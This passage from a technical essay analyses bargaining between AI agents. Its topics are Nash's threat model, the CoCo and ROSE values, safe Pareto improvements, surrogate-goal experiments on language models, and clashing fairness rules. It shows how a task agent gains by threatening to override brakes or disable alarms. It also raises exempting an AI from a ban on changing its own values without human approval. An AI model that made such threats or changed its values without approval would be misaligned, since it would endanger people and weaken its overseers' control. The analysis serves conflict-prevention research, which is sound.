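A safe stop is still a natural choice for dangerous equipment because it protects people when the negotiating software fails. But it gives a veto to an agent whose only goal is to avoid danger. For the drone carrying a donor organ, the equivalent default is to land at the first disagreement and let the organ spoil.

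One remedy is to give the safety agent some interest in output. If its utility is 1 − x² + 0.5x, its favourite speed is 0.25, and the Nash solution with a safe stop as the fallback is 0.333, which the safety agent prefers to a stop. But someone then has to decide how much danger a given amount of output is worth, which is the judgement the Nash solution was supposed to avoid.

### Choosing a threat

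In his 1953 paper, Nash let the players choose the fallback. Each player first commits to a threat, meaning the action it will take if they fail to agree, and tells the other player. They then state their demands at the same time. If some joint plan satisfies both demands, each player gets what it asked for. If no plan does, they carry out their threats. Nash assumed that something forces them to, since a threat often hurts the player who carries it out.

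The two threats determine a fallback, and the players settle on the Nash solution for that fallback. Each player therefore picks the threat that leads to the best deal for itself, even if carrying it out would be foolish.

Suppose the task agent can commit to overriding the brakes during a jam. This leaves its own fallback at 0 but lowers the safety agent's from 0 to −1, which is worse for the safety agent than full speed. The Nash speed rises from 0.577 to 0.816. If the threat lowers the safety agent's fallback to −2, the machine runs at full speed. Lowering it to −1 also raises the speed under two of the other rules, to 0.732 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 1 under the egalitarian rule.

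A threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the agent making it. If overriding the brakes also lowers the task agent's utility by 0.5, the Nash speed is 0.667, still higher than the 0.577 reached with no threat. On this machine, a threat helps the task agent when it would hurt the safety agent more than 1.155 times as much as the task agent, with each loss measured in that agent's own units. The threshold is the rate at which they can trade utility at a speed of 0.577, where an extra 0.01 of speed lowers the safety agent's utility by about 0.0115.

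The safety agent can also make threats. If it commits to damaging the motor, which lowers the task agent's fallback to −1, the speed falls to 0.333. If both agents make their threats, the speed is 0.549, close to where it started, but a breakdown in talks would be much worse for both.

### The CoCo value

When players can make side payments in money, Nash's threat model has a simple solution called the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai gave it this form in 2013.

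Suppose the task agent and the safety agent work for different firms, measure their results in dollars and can pay each other. The task agent can run the machine slowly or fast. The safety agent can monitor it or apply the brake, which costs the safety agent $1 in wear. Results are listed with the task agent's first.

| | Safety agent monitors | Safety agent brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Task agent runs slowly | $4, $6 | $0, $5 |
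| Task agent runs fast | $8, $0 | $1, −$1 |

Running slowly with monitoring gives the best total, $10. If the fallback gives the task agent d and the safety agent e, a deal adds 10 − d − e, and splitting that gain evenly leaves the task agent with (10 + d − e)/2. The task agent therefore wants a threat that makes d − e as large as possible. Because the total is fixed, the safety agent wants one that makes d − e as small as possible.

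If the task agent threatens to run slowly, d − e is −2 with monitoring and −5 with braking. If it threatens to run fast, d − e is 8 with monitoring and 2 with braking. The task agent does better by threatening to run fast whatever the safety agent threatens, and the safety agent does better by threatening to brake. So d − e is 2, and the task agent gets $6 and the safety agent $4. They don't carry out these threats. They run the machine slowly with monitoring, and the safety agent pays the task agent $2.

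The name comes from splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs, which is $5 each at best. In the competitive part, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player gets half the difference between their payoffs. Here that adds $1 to the task agent's $5 and subtracts $1 from the safety agent's $5.

If the task agent can also disable the alarms, which earns it nothing and costs the safety agent $20 whatever the safety agent does, the difference d − e becomes 20. The task agent then gets $15 and the safety agent loses $5. The machine still runs slowly with monitoring, and the alarms stay on, but the payment rises from $2 to $11. Each extra dollar of threatened damage brings the task agent 50 cents. A firm that expects its agents to bargain this way has a reason to invest in ways of hurting the other side.

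Kalai and Kalai showed that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, as Nash did for his solution. The axiom that rewards threats is monotonicity in actions, which requires that an extra option never leave a player worse off. It fails in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel can expect the other to swerve. If someone installs a wheel, the other driver can reasonably ask that they take turns going straight, which leaves the first driver worse off.

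### Solutions that depend less on threats

One alternative is to use only fallbacks that the agents would choose if talks failed. In the original dollar example, the task agent earns more by running fast whatever the safety agent does, and the safety agent then earns more by monitoring. Without a deal, the task agent can therefore expect $8 and the safety agent $0. Splitting the remaining $2 evenly gives them $9 and $1. The option to disable the alarms doesn't change this split, because the task agent would rather run fast.

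Under this rule, a small change in payoffs can change the deal a lot. Suppose the safety agent loses one cent, instead of $1, when it brakes a fast machine. It still prefers to monitor, and the deal is still $9 and $1. If it instead gains one cent by braking, it prefers to brake. The fallback becomes $1 and $0.01, and the deal becomes about $5.50 and $4.50, so a two-cent difference shifts about $3.50 to the safety agent. Some games also have several stable fallbacks, and then the agents need another way to choose between them. In Chicken, for example, each driver would choose the fallback in which the other swerves.

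Another proposal, called the ROSE value (for random-order surplus extraction), avoids the jump. It imagines that one agent, chosen at random, commits to an action first, and that the other responds by simply maximising its own payoff:

- If the task agent goes first, it commits to running fast, and the safety agent monitors. The task agent can count on $8. The safety agent then proposes running slowly, guarantees the task agent its $8 and keeps the remaining $2.
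- If the safety agent goes first, it commits to braking. The task agent would respond by running fast for $1, so the safety agent pays it $1 to run slowly and is left with $4. The task agent then proposes monitoring instead of braking, guarantees the safety agent its $4 and keeps $6.

The average is $7 for the task agent and $3 for the safety agent. Disabling the alarms doesn't change this. If the task agent committed to disabling them, the safety agent would lose $20 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to pay.

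The same idea works for agents that cannot pay each other. On the shared machine, the most either agent could get is 1. At speed x, the task agent falls short of this by 1 − x and the safety agent by x². The rule picks the speed at which these shortfalls are equal after converting one agent's utility into the other's at the rate they can trade it, which is 2x. Solving 2x(1 − x) = x² gives a speed of 0.667. If the task agent threatens to override the brakes, this speed does not change, while the Nash speed rises to 0.816. The fallback still limits what each agent can demand, so the speed is 0.774 with the backup controller and 0 with a safe stop.

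The ROSE value is not monotonic in actions, so an agent can end up worse off by gaining an option. It also resists only threats that do the same damage whatever the other side does. Suppose the safety agent can commit to braking only if the machine runs fast. The task agent's best response is then to run slowly, which gives the safety agent $6 when it goes first and raises its average from $3 to $4. This commitment is a conditional threat, but an ordinary safety interlock works the same way. The formula treats the two alike, so a designer who wants to reward interlocks but not extortion needs another way to distinguish them.

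Critics also object to how little the ROSE value gives people who have already done their work. A baker whose only choice is to hand over a finished loaf or throw it away would get one cent for it, because one cent is enough to make the baker prefer a sale. The usual reply is that the baker should agree on a price before baking, when the cost of ingredients still counts. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, and nobody has proved that every game without side payments has at least one.

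A more basic objection to any rule that disregards threats is that the other side may really have committed itself. If so, it will carry out the threat, and an agent that planned as if it wouldn't will suffer the damage. In Chicken, for example, two agents that both refuse to yield will crash.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a different approach, called a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves each side's demands and threats as they were but makes the results less harmful. More exactly, it is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. The agents don't need to agree on what is fair, or even on what would happen without the change.

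*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken. Each driver can dare (go straight) or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second 0 whatever the first driver does. The second driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede on its own.

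Before playing, the drivers sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and the agreement specifies what they must then do and pay.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

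Conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and the agreement draws on this total to make the improvements. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives it 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash. Otherwise, both swerve.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This only rescales the drivers' utilities, so each has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. A driver who would have dared in the original game should therefore write "dare". Whatever the drivers write, neither is worse off than in the original game, and at least one is better off.

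The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse for them than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale of the payoffs. A language-model agent might break the second assumption if it reacts to the wording of a situation as well as to the payoffs.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed to deal with threats. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob, who compete in a local market. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market.

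Bob can protect himself as follows:

1. He picks an action that costs Alice as much as the advertisements but does him no harm, such as burning $100 of her own money.
2. He makes his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning the money as it does about preventing the advertisements.
3. He lets Alice verify the change.
4. Alice can now threaten to burn her money, and this is as likely to succeed as her original threat.

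Suppose Bob's agent gives in to 70% of such threats. Without the surrogate goal, Alice spends $100 and Bob's business suffers in the other 30% of cases. If the agent has the surrogate goal, Alice still loses $100 in those cases, but Bob loses nothing. She gets her way as often as before, so she has no reason to object.

Bob is still exposed to extortion, because his agent leaves the market just as often. He could instead commit the agent to never giving in, but that would hurt Alice, who might make her own commitment in response or carry out the threat anyway. If he offered her money to leave him alone, he would have to work out how strong her position is, which he doesn't have to do with a surrogate goal.

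If Bob's agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. To give her one, Bob can make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, Bob has changed how his agent responds to real threats without gaining anything.

### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

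Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language-model agents can respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. The agent either gives in or refuses, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in.

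They compared four methods:

- **A prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained GPT-3.5 further on example answers. In the most successful version, the researchers paired each surrogate threat with the model's own answers to the ordinary threat.
- **A three-step procedure** used separate conversations. In the first, the model checked whether the message contained a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it answered the rewritten version without seeing the original or any mention of surrogate goals.
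- **A variant of the three-step procedure** used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless has a good reason to refuse.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, waste its owner's resources on stopping an artist from burning banknotes.

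| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Average change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering immediately | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also barely changed responses to ordinary threats or scores on tests of general ability. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, mostly because it more often refused to answer, while GPT-4's scores didn't drop. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it has the fewest side effects. However, it requires the model to rewrite threats, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that the researchers got usable results for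 only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. The researchers also had to instruct the models to give in to some threats and ignore silly ones. Without those instructions, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

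The experiment covers only the agent that receives the threat. It doesn't show whether a threatener would switch to burning money, the change that would protect Bob. Real targets also have more than two possible responses. Bob's agent might answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, but it has no obvious equivalent when Alice threatens to burn money.

### How often an improvement exists

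Even if agents can carry out a safe Pareto improvement, one may not exist in their situation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often one exists by generating 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine options per player. The table shows the share of games with a safe Pareto improvement, depending on what the players can commit to.

| What the players can commit to | Share of games |
|---|---|
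| Giving their representatives different goals | 6.4% |
| One fixed joint plan | 7.5% |
| A written game, as in the Chicken example, without payments | 9.0% |
| The same, with the option of destroying some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Giving representatives different goals, with payments between players | 12.1% |
| A written game with payments between players | 46.3% |

Payments make a big difference, but usually only one player gains. In 33% of all games, the written game with payments could make one player better off while leaving the other no better or worse off. Both could gain in about 13%. In most of those, or 8% of all games, the players preferred different improvements, so they would have to bargain over which one to adopt. Allowing payments also tended to make these disputes harder to settle.

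Random payoff tables are a rough guide to real conflicts. The figures for payments are also calculated as if players could transfer utility without losses or limits. A small firm facing ruin may not have the money to pay, and some harms have no price that both sides would accept.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a scheme that works in nearly every game, as long as an outsider is willing to place a bet. In a version of Chicken without the option to concede, each driver gets −9 if both dare, for a total of −18, and every other outcome has a total of 6. The drivers agree that if both write "dare", they will choose an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security. This leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. They sell the security in advance and split the proceeds.

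In one equilibrium of this game, each driver writes "dare" one time in six, so the security pays out once in 36 games on average and is worth 2/3. The drivers keep that money whatever happens, and nobody crashes. They must not learn the price before they play, since it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. The buyer must also be unable to influence them, because it profits when both dare.

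### Credibility and reasons to take part

A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes his agent has it. If she suspects that the agent will ignore a threat to burn money, she will threaten him with the advertisements instead. Bob therefore has to show her how the agent works and convince her that he won't change it later. The three-step procedure may be easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, because its steps are ordinary instructions, but Bob could also replace them in minutes. He could compensate Alice for the risk by choosing a surrogate threat that costs her a little less to carry out than the real one.

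A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone at least as well off if all the agents adopt it and otherwise bargain as before. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing severe conflicts between powerful AI systems, explains why an agent might still refuse. If failed talks become less harmful, the other side may demand more, just as insured people may take more risks. An agent that doesn't adopt the improvement may also bargain harder against those known to have adopted it. And the agents may insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

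Requiring an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part would partly address the first worry. In the agenda's example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and plans to trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under the improved strategies, they make the same demands, but if talks fail, both propose to fight for control without the device. Each system checks that the other's program would have made the same demand of an opponent that had refused to join.

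That check may not be enough. An agent that expects most opponents to join might demand 60% from everyone, even though it would demand only 50% from an opponent it knew would stay out. Researchers disagree about whether an improvement also has to rule this out. If it does, Bob should give his agent the surrogate goal before anyone decides what to demand. An agent that already has the goal dislikes seeing Alice burn her money, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If Bob sets the demands himself, knowing the surrogate goal will protect him, he has less reason for restraint.

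Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, all agents will choose to take part and settle on the same improvement. Their proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time and that each can verify how the others' programs would have responded to different opponents. It also assumes that agents don't expect opponents who stay out to punish them for joining. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question how far these assumptions can be relaxed.

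Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk expect advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but they worry that an early mistake could rule them out. According to the Center's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, early general-purpose systems might bargain badly because being capable in other areas doesn't necessarily make them good at bargaining. Sensible safety rules can also block safe Pareto improvements. A developer might forbid an AI system to change its own values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it can't reach anyone. The agenda suggests an exception for that case, but a developer who adds one has to trust the system to recognise a genuine surrogate goal and to be honest about whether it could have asked for approval.

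## Agents that follow different ideas of a fair deal

A negotiation can fail even if neither side makes threats or tries to cheat. Suppose two companies build the agents for the shared machine, and both want their agents to be fair. One programs the safety agent to follow the utilitarian rule, which gives a speed of 0.5. The other programs the task agent to follow the egalitarian rule, which gives 0.618. The agents' commands conflict, so the machine jams and both agents get nothing. Either speed would have given each of them at least 0.5.

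Stastny and colleagues call this problem *normative disagreement*. They represent an agent's idea of fairness with a *welfare function*, a formula that ranks joint outcomes by combining the agents' utilities into one number, such as their sum. Normative disagreement arises when principals separately train their agents with welfare functions that recommend different outcomes.

### One game with three fair answers

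The simplest example is the unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which both players get nothing if they go to different concerts. They can also choose a concert by tossing a coin that both can see. The table lists the first player's payoff first.

| | Bach | Stravinsky | Shared coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Sum | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Smaller payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
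| Product | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

The sum of the payoffs is largest at Bach, the payoffs are equal at Stravinsky, and the Nash product is largest with the coin toss. If the players go to Bach with probability p, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is largest when p is one half, as in the coin toss. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also the coin toss, because it gives each player 75% of the most that player could get.

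Suppose the first player follows the sum rule and the second follows the equality rule. The first goes to Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0, the worst result under every rule in the table. They also get 0 if they swap rules, so the failure doesn't depend on each player picking the rule that suits it. After the swap, the first player goes to Stravinsky and the second goes to Bach, each giving up its favourite concert for the other's sake.

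Some demands are selfish. If the two concerts were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player might insist on the second concert. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial welfare function (one that ignores which player is which) would rank that concert higher. The sum would fall from 25 to 12, the smaller payoff from 10 to 1, and the product from 150 to 11. Impartiality rules out some demands, but it doesn't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2).

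That choice also depends on whether the players' payoffs are comparable. Rescaling the first player's payoffs by half gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), which makes the game symmetric, and a fair coin is then acceptable under all these rules. Principals who think their utilities can't be compared therefore have little to disagree about here. But if the payoffs are dollars, the first player gains more from Bach, and someone could reasonably care about that. On the shared machine, rescaling doesn't remove the disagreement, because the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on units and still give different speeds.

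### Agents trained separately

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning agents have this problem. They used four environments:

- **A repeated prisoner's dilemma**, in which the obvious form of cooperation is for both players to cooperate every time.
- **The Coin Game**, in which a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. Any coin is worth 1 to the player who takes it, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Cooperation means leaving the other's coins alone.
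- **The unequal Bach or Stravinsky game**, played repeatedly.
- **A bargaining version of the Coin Game**, in which two coins appear at a time. The players can take the "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. The player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin" alone. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the largest total, but a more equal arrangement lets the player who benefits less sometimes take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

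The researchers tried two learning algorithms. In *learning with opponent-learning awareness* (LOLA), each agent considers how a change in its own behaviour would affect what the other agent learns next. LOLA has no explicit welfare function. The other algorithm is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then retaliating. The designer supplies a welfare function, and the agent learns one policy that maximises it and another that minimises the other player's reward. The agent switches to the second policy when it detects a defection. The researchers used two welfare functions, the sum of rewards and the same sum minus a penalty for inequality.

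After training, the agents played against either their training partner (*self-play*) or an agent from a separate training run (*cross-play*). A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed, and a score of 1 meant the result was the best possible under at least one of the welfare functions tested.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents usually cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when their welfare functions differed.

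LOLA agents could fail in the same way even though nobody gave them a welfare function. In Bach or Stravinsky, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate. Two companies' agents could therefore fail to coordinate even if both companies used the same algorithm and never thought about fairness.

In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents also sometimes punished moves that served the other agent's welfare function, because they mistook those moves for defection. Stastny and colleagues prove that, in some repeated games, two agents with different welfare functions can end up punishing each other forever.

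Hidden preferences can't explain these failures, because the experiments assumed that each agent fully knew the other's rewards. In Bach or Stravinsky, agents trained to maximise the sum of rewards sometimes learned the equal outcome instead. The researchers excluded those agents, which made the comparison between welfare functions cleaner, but the same thing can happen when a company trains an agent on one rule and gets an agent that follows another.

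### Norm-adaptive agents

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version modifies the tit-for-tat algorithm:

1. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, and the agent starts with one of them.
2. If the other agent seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again at random from its own set.
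3. If the other agent is defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

The agent checks for normative disagreement before it punishes, so it doesn't retaliate against a partner that is trying to be fair in a different way.

The random choice is useful because two agents that always switched after a mismatch would keep failing to match. Suppose both accept the sum and equality, and each picks between them with equal probability until they match. Each attempt has a one in two chance of success, so on average they miss one concert before they settle. Training episodes for this game last 20 rounds, so that is a small loss. If the agents meet only once, they still fail to match half the time.

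The scores for the bargaining version of the Coin Game were:

| | Other agent: sum only | Other agent: fairness-adjusted sum only | Other agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One agent: sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **One agent: fairness-adjusted sum only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **One agent: both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pair scored 0.12. Making one of its agents norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

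The same two welfare functions scored 0.92 when the agents swapped them, probably because the two players benefit unequally from the cooperation coin. If the favoured player follows the sum, it punishes the other for taking disagreement coins. If the favoured player follows the fairness-adjusted rule, it would tolerate the other player taking disagreement coins, but that player follows the sum and has no reason to take them.

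The algorithm still fails when the agents have no acceptable welfare function in common. If one accepts only the sum and the other only equality, neither can switch to a function the other accepts. The designer also has to list the acceptable welfare functions in advance, and such a list can't be used to resolve a disagreement about facts.

### Flexibility and exploitation

Flexible agents are easier to exploit. In Stastny and colleagues' example, an agent that accepts either the sum or the fairness-adjusted sum will follow the latter whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so an inflexible partner gets its way.

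Principals therefore face a difficult choice before their agents meet. The table shows the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky once the agents have settled on a concert or failed to agree. The averages are calculated on the assumption that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert.

| | Second player accepts both rules | Second player accepts only equality |
|---|---|---|
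| **First player accepts both rules** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First player accepts only the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better with an inflexible agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is inflexible. This is the game of Chicken again, but the companies now play it when they write the software. Norm-adaptive agents help only if at least one company decides not to insist on its own idea of a fair deal.

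Stastny and colleagues show that some version of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose that going to Bach and going to Stravinsky are both equilibria, so neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. The first player gets 2 in the Stravinsky equilibrium, so it can get at most 2 by following the sum against an opponent that follows equality. Otherwise, it would have a reason to switch. By the same argument, the second player can get at most 1 by following equality against an opponent that follows the sum. A pair of agents that does better than this limit must include one that some opponent could exploit.

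Two agents can reach the limit of (2, 1) without either giving in to the other. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. Each agent specifies which outcomes it would accept as not exploiting it, and a procedure picks an efficient outcome from those that both accept. An agent can accept less than it considers fair, as long as the other doesn't profit from it.

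In Bach or Stravinsky, the first player thinks the Bach payoffs of (4, 1) are fair, so it lets the second have no more than 1. The second thinks the Stravinsky payoffs of (2, 2) are fair, so it lets the first have no more than 2. A public lottery can give them averages of 2 and 1 if it sends both to Bach a third of the time, both to Stravinsky a third of the time, and each to a different concert otherwise. Both do better than if they always went to different concerts, but their average total is only 3, compared with 4 at Stravinsky and 5 at Bach.

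Under this arrangement, a player's payoff depends only on what the other considers fair, so a player loses nothing by exaggerating its own claim. *Cooperative Oracles* includes an example in which exaggeration lowers both players' payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma where full cooperation would give each player 1, each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each player lowers the other's limit from 0.8 by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. Both end up with about 0.77, less than the 1 they would have received by accepting equal shares.

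### Publishing a common rule

The most direct remedy is for companies to agree on a rule and publish it before they deploy their agents. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players do better under any of the three rules than if they choose different concerts. But the first player's company would prefer to publish the sum rule, and the second player's the equality rule.

An early agreement may be easier to reach because companies don't yet know which position their agents will be in. If each expects to be the first player half the time, its average payoff is 2.5 under the sum, 2.25 under the coin toss and 2 under equality, so both prefer the sum. This doesn't work if the roles are fixed. A company whose agents are always the second player gets 1 under the sum and 2 under equality, so the higher average gives it no reason to choose the sum.

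Companies could also choose a rule that the public finds fair. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked people to pick the best compromise among three health proposals, each of which affected three groups. When the highest sum and the highest Nash product belonged to different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the highest product. In one example, a proposal saves two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The equal proposal has the larger product, although its sum is smaller. People who simply prefer equality would also choose it, so this example doesn't show that people think in terms of products.

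The rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios with three possible payoff levels, and in about 17% of scenarios with random payoffs. So for many simple choices, it may not matter which of these two rules the companies publish. But on a machine with a dial, even slightly different rules can lead to incompatible commands. Moore and colleagues found that language models' judgements differed from people's in important ways, so companies shouldn't assume that a model would pick the rule their customers prefer.

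### Bargaining over the rule

If companies can't agree on a rule in advance, their agents could bargain over the rule. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), by the economist Eric van Damme, analyses a procedure for this. Each player names a rule and demands what that rule would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every outcome that gives any player more than it demanded. The players then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats.

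Suppose the safety agent names the Nash solution and the task agent names Kalai-Smorodinsky. The safety agent demands 0.667, which requires a speed of at most 0.577, and the task agent demands 0.618. The procedure removes all speeds above 0.618 and all those that give the safety agent more than 0.667. The Nash solution stays at 0.577 because it is independent of irrelevant alternatives. But the cut reduces the task agent's largest gain more than the safety agent's, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky speed falls to 0.597. It falls to 0.587 in the next round and keeps approaching 0.577, so the task agent gains nothing by naming Kalai-Smorodinsky instead of Nash.

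Van Damme proved that, among rules that satisfy certain axioms, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem under this procedure. Trockel (2002) reached a similar result with a different procedure that lets players name any bargaining solution.

These results depend on the procedure, so they don't settle which rule agents should use. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is optimal. Both procedures can produce inefficient outcomes, although Naeve-Steinweg (1999) proposed a fix for van Damme's. *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) describes another approach, in which players with different rules raise the fallback in steps until it is efficient.

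A task agent that wants 0.618 would therefore argue for Chun's procedure, and a safety agent that wants 0.577 would argue for van Damme's. Bargaining over the procedure would require another procedure, and so on. Something outside the negotiation has to settle the choice, such as a contract, a regulator or an industry standard that both principals already accept. Safe Pareto improvements don't require agents to agree on what is fair, but agents can still disagree about which improvement to adopt.

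The regress matters less when the rules give similar results. On the shared machine, the task agent gains only 0.041 by getting the Kalai-Smorodinsky speed instead of the Nash speed, but it loses everything in a jam. If holding out has more than about a 6.6% chance of causing a jam, the task agent does better by accepting the Nash solution immediately. In Bach or Stravinsky, the first player gets 4 if it wins the argument and 2 if it concedes, so holding out is worthwhile if the second player gives in more than half the time.

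### Tests with language-model agents

Few studies have directly tested normative disagreement in language-model agents. A direct test would give two agents different welfare functions in an asymmetric game and compare them with pairs that share the same one. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use symmetric games, vary how selfish the agents are, or give a welfare function to only one side.

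*FAIRGAME* (2025) tested language models in a repeated game of the Bach or Stravinsky type. The models gradually got better at choosing the same option, but coordination fell sharply when the researchers gave them selfish personalities. That drop shows the effect of selfishness, not of incompatible ideas of fairness. Affonso also included two versions of the game, with payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). Both are symmetric, so different impartial rules should lead to the same deal.

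Agents that run on the same model can also fail to coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play each other. Knowing that they were identical helped in games where both players had the same interests, but could hurt when they needed to take different roles. In Bach or Stravinsky games, one model scored −0.88 on a scale where 0 is the game-theoretic benchmark. Two copies may share an idea of fairness and still both insist, or both give way, because neither has a reason to act differently from the other.

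Language models seem to have some habits that act like norms. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of agents requested resources for their projects, and both asked for equal amounts in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of these equal splits coincided with a worse result than was possible, because the projects had different needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally in 15.9% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 10.7%. A shared habit of splitting equally could help agents from different companies reach a deal, but it can also stop them from finding out what each side needs.

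Agents told to be fair can interpret fairness differently. In the road-space experiment, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the human drivers' agent may have treated extra room for slower reactions as part of fairness. Pairs of agents told to be fair still nearly always reached a deal.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) is the study that comes closest to a direct test. In its 600 debates, two agents proposed ways to share scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One agent followed one of six ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's focus on the worst-off. The other had no framework or had instructions to discriminate against certain groups.

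Chaki and colleagues conclude that debate can produce fairer results than either agent would reach alone. However, the agents submitted separate final plans that could differ widely, so a hospital would still have to choose between them. When the Rawlsian agent debated the discriminating one, its plan met an average of 59% of the worst-served patient's needs, while its opponent's plan met 6%.

The agents also didn't reliably follow the frameworks they were given. When the other agent had no framework, the utilitarian agent scored 5.17 on expected survival, the measure it was supposed to maximise, which was lower than the 5.54 scored by an agent told to give priority to disadvantaged patients. As with the training runs that Stastny and colleagues discarded, giving an agent a rule was not enough to make it follow the rule. Companies that agree on a common welfare function would therefore need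 to test whether their agents follow it, preferably in negotiations with other companies' agents.

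## Safety requirements that cannot be traded off

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, so multiplying the safety agent's utilities by 1,000 doesn't lower the speed the agents agree on for a shared machine, even if the multiplication is meant to reflect that an accident could kill someone.

A weight can. If safety has a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and output has the remaining 1 − α, the weighted Nash solution maximises (1 − α) log x + α log(1 − x²). The slope of this sum is zero where

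x² = (1 − α) / (1 + α)

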